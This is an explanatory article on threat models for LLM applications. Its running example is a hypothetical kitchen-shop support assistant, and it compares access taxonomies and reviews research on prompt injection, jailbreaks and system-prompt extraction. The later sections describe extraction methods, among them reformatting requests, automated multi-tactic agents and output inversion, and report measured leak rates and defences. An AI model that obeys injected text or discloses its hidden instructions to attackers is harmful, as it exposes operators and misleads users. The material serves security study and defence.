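# Threat Models for LLM Applications by Level of Access: System Prompts, Filters, Internal Data and API Limits

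## What does an LLM application consist of, and what can a tester reach?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes text and computes which token (a word or part of a word) is likely to come next. An LLM application, such as a support assistant on a shop's website or a program that summarises email, combines such a model with other software. It usually includes instructions that it does not display to users, and often filters, a store of documents and some tools. Many companies that offer these applications rent the model from a provider instead of training it themselves, and reach the provider's computers through an application programming interface (API).

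Any of these parts can fail, and a person's access determines which failures they can trigger or notice. A customer has only a chat box, while an employee may also have access to the hidden instructions, documents and logs. A report that an attack worked therefore means little without a description of what the attacker could see and change.

### One request, from chat box to screen

A hypothetical online shop for kitchen equipment runs a support assistant. Its developers wrote a system prompt (sometimes called a pre-prompt), hidden text placed before the user's message to set the model's role and rules. They used it to instruct the model to keep to the shop's business and to promise refunds of up to 50 euros; larger refunds go to staff. The assistant has one tool, which looks up an order by its number. It can also search a store of internal policy documents, which holds the returns policy,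 notes for staff on suspicious claims, and warranty sheets that suppliers upload. An input filter rejects abusive or off-topic messages. An output filter looks for card numbers and for passages from documents marked internal.

A customer writes that the kettle in order 4821 arrived cracked and asks for a refund. An input filter, which may be a list of words or a second model trained to classify text, checks the message first. If the message passes, program code assembles the context, which is everything the model reads for this reply. The code includes the earlier conversation each time because the model keeps no memory between calls. It also searches the document store for passages that resemble the customer's message and adds the best matches, a step called retrieval. Harang (2024), in *Practical LLM Security*, a talk by a security architect at NVIDIA, describes retrieval as two passes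 in a fixed order, first to look up passages and then to generate the answer.

The developer must also describe the tool so that the model can request it, giving its name, a plain English explanation and a list of its inputs. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, a guide for developers who use Claude models, the API combines the tool definitions, the tool settings and the developer's own system prompt into a single system prompt, so the shop's refund rule and the description of its order lookup end up in the same block of text.

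The model then computes a probability for every possible next token. The software draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until it meets a stopping condition. Because the draw is random, the same message can get different answers, so a tester can't conclude much from one failed attempt.

To answer the question about the kettle, the assistant needs the order record, which the model cannot fetch. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model produces a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and gives the order number. The shop's code carries out the request, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. OpenAI (2025) gives a complete example in its guide to the gpt-oss message format. A user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The model writes a one-line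 note to itself that it needs the weather function, then a request with the city's name. The application appends the answer ("sunny") and sends the model everything from the beginning, including the note. With tools, the number of rounds isn't fixed in advance, because the model's output determines whether there is another.

The final steps are the output filter and the display, which omits much of the text the application has handled. OpenAI's format sorts the model's output into three channels, one for the answer, one for its reasoning, and one mainly for tool calls. In its guide, OpenAI warns developers not to show users the reasoning, because it did not train the reasoning to the same safety standards as the answer. The customer therefore sees only two sentences about a kettle. The application does not display the refund rule, the policy passages, the tool description, the order record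 or the reasoning, which perhaps runs to a page.

### "Hidden" means not displayed

Developers work with a chat as a list of messages, each labelled with a role such as system, user or assistant. To the model, a chat is "still just a sequence of tokens", according to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the manual for a widely used software library. A template joins the messages into one string and adds control tokens to mark where each message begins and which role it belongs to. Different models expect different control tokens, and a model given the wrong ones performs much worse.

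The refund limit and the complaint about the kettle therefore reach the model in the same sequence, perhaps a few hundred tokens apart. The limit has to be in the model's input to affect the reply. The website does not display it, but the model can repeat text from its input in its reply. Some developers do not want to keep their system prompts secret. *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (Willison, 2025) points out that Anthropic publishes most of the system prompts for its chat models.

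OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* (2025), an entry in a list of security risks, advises developers to treat the system prompt neither as a secret nor as a security control. One of its examples is a bank's chatbot whose system prompt states a daily transaction limit of 5,000 dollars. OWASP sees the fundamental risk less in someone reading that figure than in the bank relying on a language model to enforce the limit. The same applies to the shop's 50-euro limit. If the payment system pays whatever the assistant promises, the limit holds only when the model follows one sentence in its prompt. If the payment system checks the amount itself, a customer who talks the assistant into promising 400 euros gets only a written promise, which they may then dispute with the shop's staff.

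A deeper difficulty is that the single sequence carries instructions and data together. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, compares it with the old telephone network, where control signals shared a line with callers' voices and a whistle could pass for a command. AT&T fixed that by moving the signals to a separate channel, a design that became standard in the 1980s. Databases had a similar flaw, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a database command. Programmers prevent it in a similar way, by sending the command and the data separately so that the database never interprets the data as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that instructions and data can't be separated this way inside a language model, because the model only ever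 predicts the next token. He thinks the flaw may never be completely fixed, and recommends that designers assume it will remain and limit what a misled model can do.

Role labels are the nearest thing to a boundary. When instructions conflict, OpenAI's guide ranks system first, then developer, user, assistant and tool. But the model has learned this ranking, and it can only work if the model keeps track of where each piece of text came from. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested this by putting identical text under different role labels and training simple classifiers, called probes, to recognise each label's effect on the model's internal activity. The probes were then applied to a conversation about gardening, labelled entirely as user text. For passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning, they gave an average probability of 85 per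 cent for reasoning and 2 per cent for user text. That case study used one small open model, gpt-oss-20b. On other models, user-style text under a tool label also registered mostly as user text.

### Threat models, jailbreaks and injections

A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) argues that without a stated threat model, a claim that a defence works is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) separates attackers' knowledge, which covers what they have access to or know about, from their capability, which covers what they can alter. At the shop, a supplier may never have seen the system prompt but can still change what the model reads, while an analyst with read-only access to the chat logs may have seen the whole prompt but can't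 change anything.

*Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical threat model. The attacker wants the hidden system prompt but knows neither its text nor the model's internals. They have only the public interface, but can send any number of queries and repeat them. The defender runs the platform and has the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), but will not retrain the model for one application because other products depend on it. If the number of queries were capped, the same experiment would test a different threat model. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey whose topics include attacks on robots, states the general rule that success rates are not directly comparable across threat models or attackers' goals.

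Willison (2024), the programmer who named prompt injection, complained that people kept using the term when they meant jailbreaking. In his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, a jailbreak attacks the safety filters built into the model itself. Prompt injection attacks an application, and is possible only when the application joins untrusted text to the developer's trusted prompt.

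In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who writes input meant to override the application's instructions. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in a document, email or web page that the model later reads. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes in its classification of attacks on AI that the victim of an indirect injection is in many cases the user. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it.

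A customer who gets the shop's assistant to explain how to build a weapon has jailbroken the model, and might be able to do the same on any other product that uses it. A customer whose message makes the assistant disregard the 50-euro limit has carried out a direct prompt injection. A supplier who hides a sentence in a warranty sheet that makes the assistant recommend the supplier's own kettles has carried out an indirect prompt injection, and the customer with the cracked kettle has no way of knowing about it.

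Not everyone keeps to this usage. An older version of OWASP's *LLM01* used "jailbreaking" as another name for direct injection. NIST classifies jailbreaks under "direct prompting attacks" and also describes a jailbreak that overrides the system prompt. Harang uses the word to mean making a model disobey its system prompt or guardrails, and barely considers it a security problem. Two studies that both report "jailbreak success" may therefore have measured quite different things.

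### Testing the model and testing the application

To test a model alone, the tester sends text directly to it, with their own system prompt or none. In a test of an application, the same text passes through the application's filters and is combined with its system prompt, documents and tool results. A result from one test may therefore not hold in the other. For example, a retrieved document may lead the model to comply with a request it refused when tested alone, or an output filter may block a reply the model would otherwise give.

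Some faults lie outside the model. Harang reports several from deployed systems, including tools that ran model-written database queries or program code without proper safeguards, wrong permissions on confidential documents, and insecure storage of logs containing users' conversations. Even thorough testing of the model alone would not reveal these. Verma, Krishna and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* that red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses, has to cover the whole application. Testing the model is still useful for more than one application because, as NIST observes, a weakness in one widely used model can affect every product built on it.

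### Who can reach which part

For Harang, an attacker is anyone who can get content into the prompt, including many people who never open the chat window.

| Person | Can see | Can change |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | The replies on the screen | Their own messages |
| Supplier | Their own documents | Their own documents in the store |
| Outside developer with an API key to the same model | Raw replies, sometimes with token probabilities | The entire prompt and settings such as randomness, but nothing of the shop's |
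| Hired tester | Whatever the shop agrees to | Whatever the shop agrees to |
| Insider at the shop | System prompt, filter rules, documents, logs | Often most of these |

NIST has names for these powers. The customer and the developer both have query access, the ability to send the model text. The developer has more of it, since NIST grades query access by how far a person can steer the generation and how much comes back, such as whether the reply includes log-probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to possible tokens). The supplier has resource control, the power to alter material that the model will read while it runs. In the table, only the outside developer might have model control, the power to alter the weights, and only if the provider sells fine-tuning (further training on a customer's own examples). Even the shop's insider lacks it, since the shop rents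 its model. Verma and colleagues expect attacks that need the weights or the training data to come mostly from insiders with access to the training process or from state agencies. Researchers commonly sort these positions into black-box, grey-box and white-box access, by how much of the system's internals a person can see.

One person can also hold two of these positions. A supplier who uploads a warranty sheet cannot see what happens to it, but can open the shop's website, ask the assistant about kettles as a customer, read the answer, and upload a revised sheet.

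## How are levels of access classified?

An attacker can combine several kinds of access, as when a supplier also chats as a customer, and studies would be hard to compare if each described its attacker from scratch. Researchers have therefore proposed standard classes of access. Some are based on how much of a model an auditor can inspect, and others on the part of the system where the attacker gets in. The two approaches often classify the same person at the kitchen shop differently.

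### How much of the model a person can inspect

The terms black-box, grey-box and white-box come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) applies them to audits of AI systems. An auditor with black-box access can write inputs and study the system's outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible tokens or some of the model's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer). White-box access covers the whole system, including the weights and the gradients (how a small change to an input or a weight would change the result). It also lets the auditor fine-tune the model.

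Casper and colleagues add two categories. With "de facto white-box" access, an auditor can run any process on the model through the company's computers but can't copy the weights. "Outside-the-box" access gives an auditor information about how a company built and deployed the system, such as source code, training data, deployment details and internal test results.

Queries alone are enough to run test sets, attacks written by hand, attacks that already worked on another model, and automated searches that need no gradients. Attacks guided by token probabilities need grey-box access. Gradient-based attacks, fine-tuning and close study of the model's internal mechanisms need white-box access, although de facto white-box access is enough. Outside-the-box access, such as access to documentation, allows none of these methods by itself because it doesn't let an auditor query the model. It can be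 combined with the other kinds of access but doesn't rank above them.

A customer of the shop has black-box access. The engineer who maintains the assistant also has black-box access to the model, because the provider keeps the weights. The engineer has plenty of outside-the-box information as well, including the system prompt and the filter rules, but the engineer's main advantage over the customer is the ability to rewrite both. Casper and colleagues have no separate category for that ability, or for the supplier, who can upload a warranty sheet but can't query anything.

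Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish between model access, information and time. They wrote for outside evaluators who check new models for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for companies to give such evaluators "appropriate" access, and Charnock and colleagues wanted to make that word more concrete.

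Their broad black-box category includes ordinary queries before release, earlier versions of the model saved during training, versions not trained to refuse harmful requests, the model's reasoning, and a switch that turns off the input and output filters. Grey-box access adds log-probabilities, some activations, the filters' results and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data. White-box access adds gradients, full activations and direct access to the filters, so the evaluator can test them separately from the model.

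Charnock and colleagues grade information about training data, deployment settings, safety measures and the company's own evaluations as minimal, substantial or comprehensive. The system prompt counts as minimal information. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, while the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

The authors combine model access, information and time into three access levels. AL1 provides black-box access and minimal information, AL2 grey-box access and substantial information, and AL3 white-box access and comprehensive information. AL1 and AL2 allow at least 20 business days, and AL3 allows more. AL1 also includes the design and measured performance of the safety filters, which the authors elsewhere grade as substantial information. It does so because the Code expects evaluators to judge whether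 safety measures work. The authors describe their list as a menu and tell companies that they need not offer the same level of model access, information and time.

The shop could not give a hired tester AL1 access, because the earlier versions of the model and the version that doesn't refuse belong to the provider. It can show the tester its system prompt and turn off its own filters. By Charnock and colleagues' definitions, that tester still has black-box access to the model, and so does a customer typing into the chat box. Two reports of a "black-box test" of the same assistant could therefore involve different access, and attacks that worked for the tester might not work for the customer.

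AL1 to AL3 are easy to confuse with the four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes for audits of whole AI companies. An AAL rates how much confidence to place in an audit's conclusions. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, and at the highest they can rule out significant deception. *Frontier AI Auditing* also warns of "abstraction errors", in which someone tests one component in isolation and draws a conclusion about the whole. An example would be taking the rented model's good refusal scores as evidence that the shop's order lookup checks who is asking.

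### Where an attack gets in

Verma and colleagues sort attacks into five categories, from least to most access required. The first covers the text that a user types into an application. The second covers the API's settings, stored embeddings (lists of numbers that represent texts for searching) and proxy models, which are other models on which an attacker can test attacks beforehand. The third covers material the model reads besides the user's message, such as retrieved documents, worked examples and tool descriptions. The fourth and fifth cover white-box access to the weights, the training process and the training data.

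Some attacks need different levels of access at different times. For example, an attacker might plant a trigger phrase in the training data and type it into a chat box months later. Verma and colleagues classify each attack by the highest access it needs in either planning or execution, so this one is a training-time attack even though its last step needs only chat access. MITRE's *AI Model Access*, an entry in the widely used ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI, also notes that an attacker may use different levels of access at different stages, from preparation to impact.

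The boxes classify attacks by entry point, regardless of how far the attacker gets afterwards. Verma and colleagues recount an attack on a fictional food-delivery service built on GPT-4, with functions for showing the menu, placing an order and checking whether a customer qualifies for a refund. Using only the chat, researchers obtained the full technical description of the functions and got the application to run database queries containing unchecked text of their choosing. The attack belongs in box one, although it reached the database. The classification would be less clear if an attacker had tampered with the functions themselves, because Verma and colleagues assign compromised functions to box two in their text but draw tools in box three.

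NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attackers separately by what they can do and what they know. The four capabilities it lists for generative AI are query access, resource control, model control and training data control, which means inserting or altering training examples. White-box attackers know everything about the system, black-box attackers know little or nothing, and grey-box attackers fall in between, for example because they know the model's architecture but not its weights. According to NIST, analysts study white-box attacks mainly to see how a system holds up against the worst case. NIST also treats attackers who know which defences they face as white-box.

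This scheme fits the shop's people better because it covers both the supplier and the analyst who has read the system prompt in the logs. But NIST's four capabilities do not include editing the system prompt or disabling a filter. Its older list, for predictive AI, included control of source code, which has no equivalent in the list for generative AI.

In 2023 the cybersecurity consultant GTKlondike took another approach in *Threat Modeling LLM Applications*, a post for the AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists. The post marks the trust boundaries on a diagram of a typical application, which are the places where one part should not automatically trust what another sends. The first boundary is between the model and outside sources of text, including users, websites and emails. It applies in both directions, since a manipulated reply can harm the user who receives it. A second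 separates the model from the functions it can request, and a third separates it from private data. GTKlondike checks the boundaries against a standard list of threats and finds seven weaknesses. One is that a model has no built-in way to handle authorisation, so the data store has to control who may read what.

The post also assumes that the application uses a private or fine-tuned model and stores conversations. The application checks who may use the model, but not what passes between the model and the other internal parts, and it has no filters between the model and its functions or data. The post treats unrestricted access to the model's API as a threat, but leaves out ordinary web security flaws and attempts to overload the service.

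GTKlondike states these assumptions explicitly, so a reader can compare them with a real system. The assumption about a private model fails for the shop, which rents an ordinary one. The assumption about filters holds, since the shop's two filters check only incoming messages and outgoing replies. The assumption that text from the server-side functions comes only from internal channels would be dangerous here, because the shop's internal store contains a warranty sheet written by an outside supplier. An engineer who copied the diagram unchanged would put the supplier's text on the wrong side of the first boundary.

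### The same power under different names

The schemes disagree even about simple cases.

| Power | Verma and colleagues | Casper and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| See token probabilities | Black-box (box two) | Grey-box | Grey-box | Query access |
| Fine-tune the model | White-box (boxes four and five) | White-box | Grey-box | Model control |
| Switch off the filters | No category | More than black-box | Black-box | No category |
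| Read the system prompt | No category | Outside-the-box, as a deployment detail | Minimal information | Attacker's knowledge |
| Add a document to the store | Box three | No category | No category | Resource control |

Some of these differences are only in wording, but the one in the last row is more serious. Casper, Charnock and their colleagues had in mind experts whom a company invites to inspect its model. An invited auditor can ask to see the documents and doesn't need to plant one, so neither scheme includes a person who can only write something that the model will read later. This omission matters little for a model tested alone, but for an application with a document store, it leaves out the attacker behind every indirect prompt injection.

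Access to an application is also divided among several organisations, which auditors of one company's model can mostly ignore. Charnock and colleagues do include some information about the components around the model. AL2 covers the configuration of tools and data access, and AL3 covers the steps for filtering outside sources of knowledge. But an evaluator could have all of this information without being allowed to upload a test document and see what happens.

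The schemes made for attacks also leave gaps. In ATLAS, "AI Model Access" ranges from full knowledge of a model's internals, through an API, to indirect use of a product that contains the model. According to *A Security Meta-Model for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2026), ATLAS does not model the separate stages of retrieval, or how a threat's relevance depends on the way a company has set up its system. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) starts from the setup and sorts threats by type of application and by design choices, such as where the prompts come from and which resources the model can reach. This helps a developer decide which threats to worry about, but it doesn't provide a way to compare attackers.

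### Why the customer and the supplier cannot be ranked

Levels of access form a ladder only if each level allows everything the levels below it allow. If the supplier never opens the shop's website, neither the supplier nor the customer ranks above the other. The supplier can add a document but can't send a message or read a reply, while the customer can send messages and read replies but can't add a document.

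A person's access can be described as a set of permissions. One person ranks above another only if their set contains everything in the other's and something more. The supplier can only add documents, while the customer can only send messages and read replies, so neither ranks above the other. These three yes-or-no permissions allow eight different sets, but a single ladder of access levels can include at most four of them.

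Verma and colleagues' order nevertheless ranks the supplier, in box three, above both the customer, in box one, and an outside developer with an API key, in box two. Their discussion of box three includes an attack that poisons Wikipedia pages just before a scheduled copy. This attack takes planning and expertise, and they think a state could manage it better than a hostile journalist. But uploading a warranty sheet is ordinary business for the shop's supplier, while using the provider's API requires some programming.

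Which position is stronger depends on what the attacker wants. *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a formal threat model for applications that use retrieval. It classifies adversaries by whether they can see inside the model and the search system, and whether they already know something about the training data or the documents. The weakest adversary has neither advantage and the strongest has both. The paper does not rank the two in the middle, because their relative strength depends on goals and context.

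One of their definitions shows how the usefulness of a kind of access depends on the adversary's goal, which here is to learn whether a particular document is in the store. A referee tosses a fair coin to decide whether to pick a document from inside or outside the store. The adversary sends a question, receives the application's reply along with the chosen document, and guesses how the coin landed. The store keeps its contents private if no adversary with realistic computing power can guess correctly with a probability noticeably above one half. A supplier who never sees a reply can only guess at random, so they couldn't find out whether a rival's sheet is in the store. But the supplier, unlike the customer, has a way to try to make the assistant recommend a certain brand of kettle to strangers.

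A ladder also doesn't show when one person holds two positions. Under Verma and colleagues' rule of classifying by highest access, a supplier who also chats with the assistant and a supplier who never sees a reply both go in box three. But only the first can revise a sheet after seeing how the assistant answered.

Several recent papers describe the attacker by what they can write instead of using a ranking. The adversary in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) "controls content, not code", for example a product description, an email or a support ticket, and may want the application to send a refund to an account the attacker chooses. If the shop's assistant also summarised old support tickets for staff, any customer could plant text in them for the assistant to read, and would gain this power without anyone granting a new permission.

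Two attackers can still be ranked when one has all the other's permissions and more. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) studies an attacker who can influence what an assistant reads but can't alter its tools, and notes that an attacker who could also define a malicious tool would be stronger. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, list seven attacker models, including the user with a prompt, the person who controls outside content, the supplier of tampered software and the insider, and stress that the seven overlap. A realistic attacker might begin as an ordinary user, poison a public web page, wait for the application to retrieve it, and use the result to gain further access.

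### Access component by component

A person can know one part of an application completely and another hardly at all. *MARAGE* (2025) examines attacks that extract documents from applications with retrieval. Its attacker can only send questions to the application and doesn't know how it searches or assembles the prompt, but in one of the paper's scenarios the attacker has the weights of the application's model. Similarly, if the shop replaced its rented model with one that anyone can download, the customer could study the weights but would still know nothing about the filters, so both "black-box" and "white-box" would apply to that customer.

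*Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks on retrieval, accordingly describes threats separately for the document collection, the search system and the model. The same can be done for a whole application by asking four questions about each component. Can the person observe its effects, read it, change it, or switch it off? For the shop, the answers might look like this:

| Component | Observe its effects | Read it | Change it | Switch it off |
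|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Customer | Analyst, engineer | Engineer | Engineer |
| Input filter | Customer, when it rejects a message | Engineer | Engineer | Engineer |
| Output filter | Customer, if a blocked reply is recognisable | Engineer | Engineer | Engineer |
| Document store | Customer | Supplier (own sheets), engineer | Supplier (own sheets), engineer | Engineer |
| Order lookup | Customer (own orders) | Engineer | Engineer | Engineer |
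| Model | Customer, outside developer | Provider | Provider | Provider; the engineer can replace it |

The customer appears only in the first column, and the supplier only in the row for the document store. They share no entries, which matches the earlier comparison. The engineer appears in most of the table's cells, although the schemes for auditing models classify both the engineer and the customer as having black-box access.

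Observing a system's replies is different from reading its rules. A customer who asks for refunds of 40, 50 and 60 euros may work out the limit from the replies, but could mistake a random refusal for a rule. The analyst can read the sentence that sets the limit, but neither of them can change it. The columns are also not cumulative. The supplier changes the store without observing the result, and the shop could let a hired tester bypass a filter while keeping its rules secret. A tester who can switch a filter off can send the same message with and without it to tell whether the filter or the model stopped an attack.

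The names in the table's cells don't show how much access a tester has. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang distinguish an ordinary user from an adversary who sends many queries and adjusts each to the last reply, yet both would have the same entries in the table. The table would also omit NIST's distinction between a reply alone and a reply with token probabilities, and Charnock and colleagues' 20 business days of access. A usable description of a tester's access therefore needs to state, alongside the table, how many messages the tester could send, what came back with each reply, and how long the access lasted.

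## Can an outsider recover a hidden system prompt?

A customer of the kitchen shop can't open the file that holds the assistant's system prompt. But the model reads that text before every reply, and outsiders have found two ways to recover it. They can ask the model for the text, either directly or through a disguised request. They can also infer it from answers to ordinary questions, without the model repeating any of it.

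In the best-known early case, in February 2023, users got Microsoft's search chatbot, Bing Chat, to print its hidden rules, which gave its name as Sydney. Simple queries were enough, according to *PSM* (Jawad and Brunel, 2025), a paper about defending system prompts. *Ignore Previous Prompt* (2022) had already treated prompt leaking as one goal of prompt injection. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023) then showed that plain text requests recovered secret prompts from many models, and in 2024 a benchmark called Raccoon sorted the known requests into 14 types. Other researchers found that year that an attacker could lead a model towards disclosure over several turns of conversation.

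### Asking for the text

In June 2026 Yang and colleagues reported that 1,064 of 1,200 public applications, or 89 per cent, leaked their system prompts when asked. They tested 200 applications from each of six platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store and ByteDance's Coze, using a set of requests that security communities had shared online. They sent each request to every application ten times. Leak rates ranged from 81 to 93.5 per cent across the platforms. They counted an application as leaking if its developer confirmed the text. Without confirmation, they required consistent content in at least seven of ten replies, and two people who read the logs separately had to agree that it was a leak.

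In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a program to automate requests for hidden system prompts. They had noticed that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, printed its own instructions of about 7,000 tokens on request, and could then get its helper programs to print theirs. So they gave a coding agent 28 tactics, 14 for single messages and 14 for longer conversations. The agent scored each tactic by adding its success rate so far to a bonus that shrank with use, then tried the tactic with the highest score. This favoured tactics that had worked while still giving the others a chance to be tried.

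In January 2026 the agent made up to 20 attempts on each of 41 commercial models, and the researchers report success on all 41. A single request was enough for 33 of them, while the other eight, mostly OpenAI's GPT models, took a longer conversation. But the researchers judged success by whether a model's answers agreed with one another. Only one recovered text, from xAI's Grok, was verbatim. Another 12 contained detailed rules, and the remaining 28 had little beyond a basic identity and general advice to be helpful, honest and harmless. The researchers reached the models through an API, where the caller normally writes the system prompt, so some of the 41 may have had little or no hidden text to recover.

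A model that refuses a direct request for its system prompt may still reveal it when asked for it in another format. Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026), in *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, wrote 80 system prompts containing secrets and kept the 46 that all their test models protected against direct requests. They then requested the same instructions in other formats. GPT-4.1-mini leaked at least part of 44 of the 46 prompts when asked to use one common configuration-file format, and of three when asked to use Morse code. IBM's Granite model leaked about half the time with configuration formats. Another model judged the replies, and any fragment or paraphrase counted as a leak.

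The paper's explanation is that models learn to recognise and refuse requests for their instructions, but treat a request to reformat text as harmless clerical work. Tiny changes in wording also changed the rates considerably. All seven models answer without a separate reasoning step, and none is among today's strongest, so the exact percentages may not apply to newer products.

### Working it out from ordinary replies

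A reply carries traces of the instructions behind it. In *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024) trained a small language model, output2prompt, to reconstruct a prompt from those traces. It needs only the text of replies, whereas an earlier method needed the probabilities of possible next tokens, which many APIs withhold.

For training data, they had GPT-3.5 write 25,000 system prompts of about 200 tokens, each based on the name and description of a real GPT Store application. They then gave GPT-3.5 four ordinary requests under each prompt. It had to describe itself, suggest questions a user could ask, list situations where it would be useful, and compare itself with ChatGPT. Each request called for 16 short replies, for a total of 64 per prompt.

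The model output2prompt is trained to maximize the probability of the true hidden prompt given 64 replies. To recover the prompt of an unfamiliar application, it takes 64 of the application's replies as input and generates a prompt, choosing the most likely token at each step. It encodes each reply separately to save memory, so the memory needed for *n* replies of *l* tokens grows with *nl*² instead of *n*²*l*². Training took about four hours on one graphics processor.

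On real GPT Store prompts, the method recovered much of the purpose but very little of the wording. The reconstructions scored 89.9 out of 100 for similarity of meaning, measured by how closely the embeddings of the original and the reconstruction point in the same direction. They scored only 6.4 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures shared word sequences. GPT-4o judged that 65.5 per cent of them would probably produce outputs like those of the originals.

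Even a score of 89.9 is less impressive than it looks. In *PromptKeeper*, Jiang, Jin and He (2024) ran output2prompt on replies from Llama 3.1 8B, using prompts from the same GPT Store collection and the same kind of embedding, and the reconstructions scored 90.9. When they removed the system prompt, so that the replies could contain no information about it, the score was still 83.0. Most of the similarity seems to come from what any two descriptions of a chatbot have in common.

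The method also misses rules that ordinary questions never trigger. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a prompt that tells the model to act as a historian until the user types a certain word, and then as a technologist. Someone who doesn't know the word would recover only the historian role. At the kitchen shop, the four requests would probably show that the assistant helps with orders and returns, but they might not reveal the 50-euro limit. That would be enough for a competitor building a similar assistant, but not for a customer who wants to know how large a refund to ask for.

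### Telling a real prompt from an invented one

A model asked for its instructions can invent them, because it produces probable text and plausible instructions for a shop assistant are easy to write. A customer could receive a list of rules, including a refund limit of 100 euros, that nobody at the shop wrote.

The easiest check is to repeat the request. Invented details tend to vary between attempts, so Yang and colleagues required seven consistent replies out of ten. A stricter check is to ask in different ways, since two very different requests are less likely to produce the same invented details. Zheng and colleagues combined both checks. They measured how similar the answers were when the agent repeated a tactic and when it changed tactics, then counted an average of 0.7 or more as a success. A model could therefore pass with a similarity of only 0.5 across tactics if it scored 0.9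 on repeats of the same tactic.

Both kinds of agreement can be wrong, because a model will consistently repeat a falsehood it learned in training, however the question is put. Of the 41 models, 11 named a company other than their real developer, and six of those never gave the right one, whatever tactic the agent used. Zheng and colleagues attribute these errors to training on text produced by other companies' models.

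Comparison with the true text is much stronger evidence, when a tester can get it. xAI had published Grok's system prompt, and the agent's version scored 0.89 for similarity to it. For one of Claude Code's helper programs, the agent's version scored 0.94 against text that others had taken from the software package. Its versions for two open-source coding assistants scored 0.87 and 0.67. In tests with known prompts, agreement between answers also correlated with accuracy at 0.94. But all these systems certainly had prompts, so the results don't show whether the thin texts from the 28 other models were genuine.

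A tester who can edit the system prompt can plant a canary, a unique harmless string. If the string appears in a reply, something from the prompt has leaked, but its absence is much weaker evidence that nothing has. In *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, Gakh and Bahsi (2025) tested the canary alarms in two open-source security tools, Vigil and Rebuff, by sending a document assistant 11,000 attack messages that they had already checked for success. With default settings, the alarms caught between 0 and 1 per cent of the leaks, depending on the type of attack. The model may often have left out the meaningless string when it repeated the instructions around it.

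The researchers then added a line to the prompt for Rebuff that told the model when to include the canary in a reply. Detection rose to between 41 and 94 per cent, but the canary's appearance became weaker proof of a leak, because a model that obeys the line could print the canary without any of the other instructions.

Even when the evaluator has the true prompt, the measured success of an attack can depend on how leaks are scored. Jawad and Brunel used two scores. The first is the length of the longest sequence of tokens that appears in the same order in the reply and the true prompt, divided by the number of tokens in the true prompt. A score of at least 0.9 counts as a leak. For the second, another language model judges whether the reply contains a paraphrase of the whole prompt. When they sent polite requests to GPT-5-mini, the attack success rate was 0 per cent by the first score and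 54 per cent by the second.

Suppose the shop's rule reads "Promise refunds of up to 50 euros and pass larger refunds to staff." A German translation would reveal the whole rule but share almost no words with it. A reply with "500" instead of "50" would match 12 of the 13 words, or 92 per cent, and would count as a leak by the first score even though it gets the limit wrong. For a secret as short as a number, a tester should check the number itself.

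### Which defence answers which attack

The simplest defence against a direct request is a sentence in the system prompt that forbids disclosure. About 52 per cent of the leaking applications in the study by Yang and colleagues had such a sentence. Even if all 136 applications that didn't leak had one too, about 80 per cent of the applications with the sentence would still have leaked.

Controlled tests also found that telling a model not to reveal its prompt had modest effects. Zheng and colleagues gave four leading models known prompts and measured how closely the extracted text resembled them. A simple ban on revealing the prompt reduced average similarity from 0.719 to 0.676, though similarity rose slightly for Claude Opus 4.5. A longer warning that described the known types of attack reduced the average to 0.587.

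Yang and colleagues looked for the reason inside three small open models. They measured how attention, which determines how strongly each earlier token influences the next one, was split between the ban and the attacker's message. In successful attacks, the ban's share was usually lower from the first token of the reply. Their defence, AREA, inserts a short series of trained numbers after the ban to draw attention back to it. They report that it matches the strongest defences they tested and keeps applications over 33 per cent more usable. But it needs access to the model's weights, so the shop's provider would have to install it.

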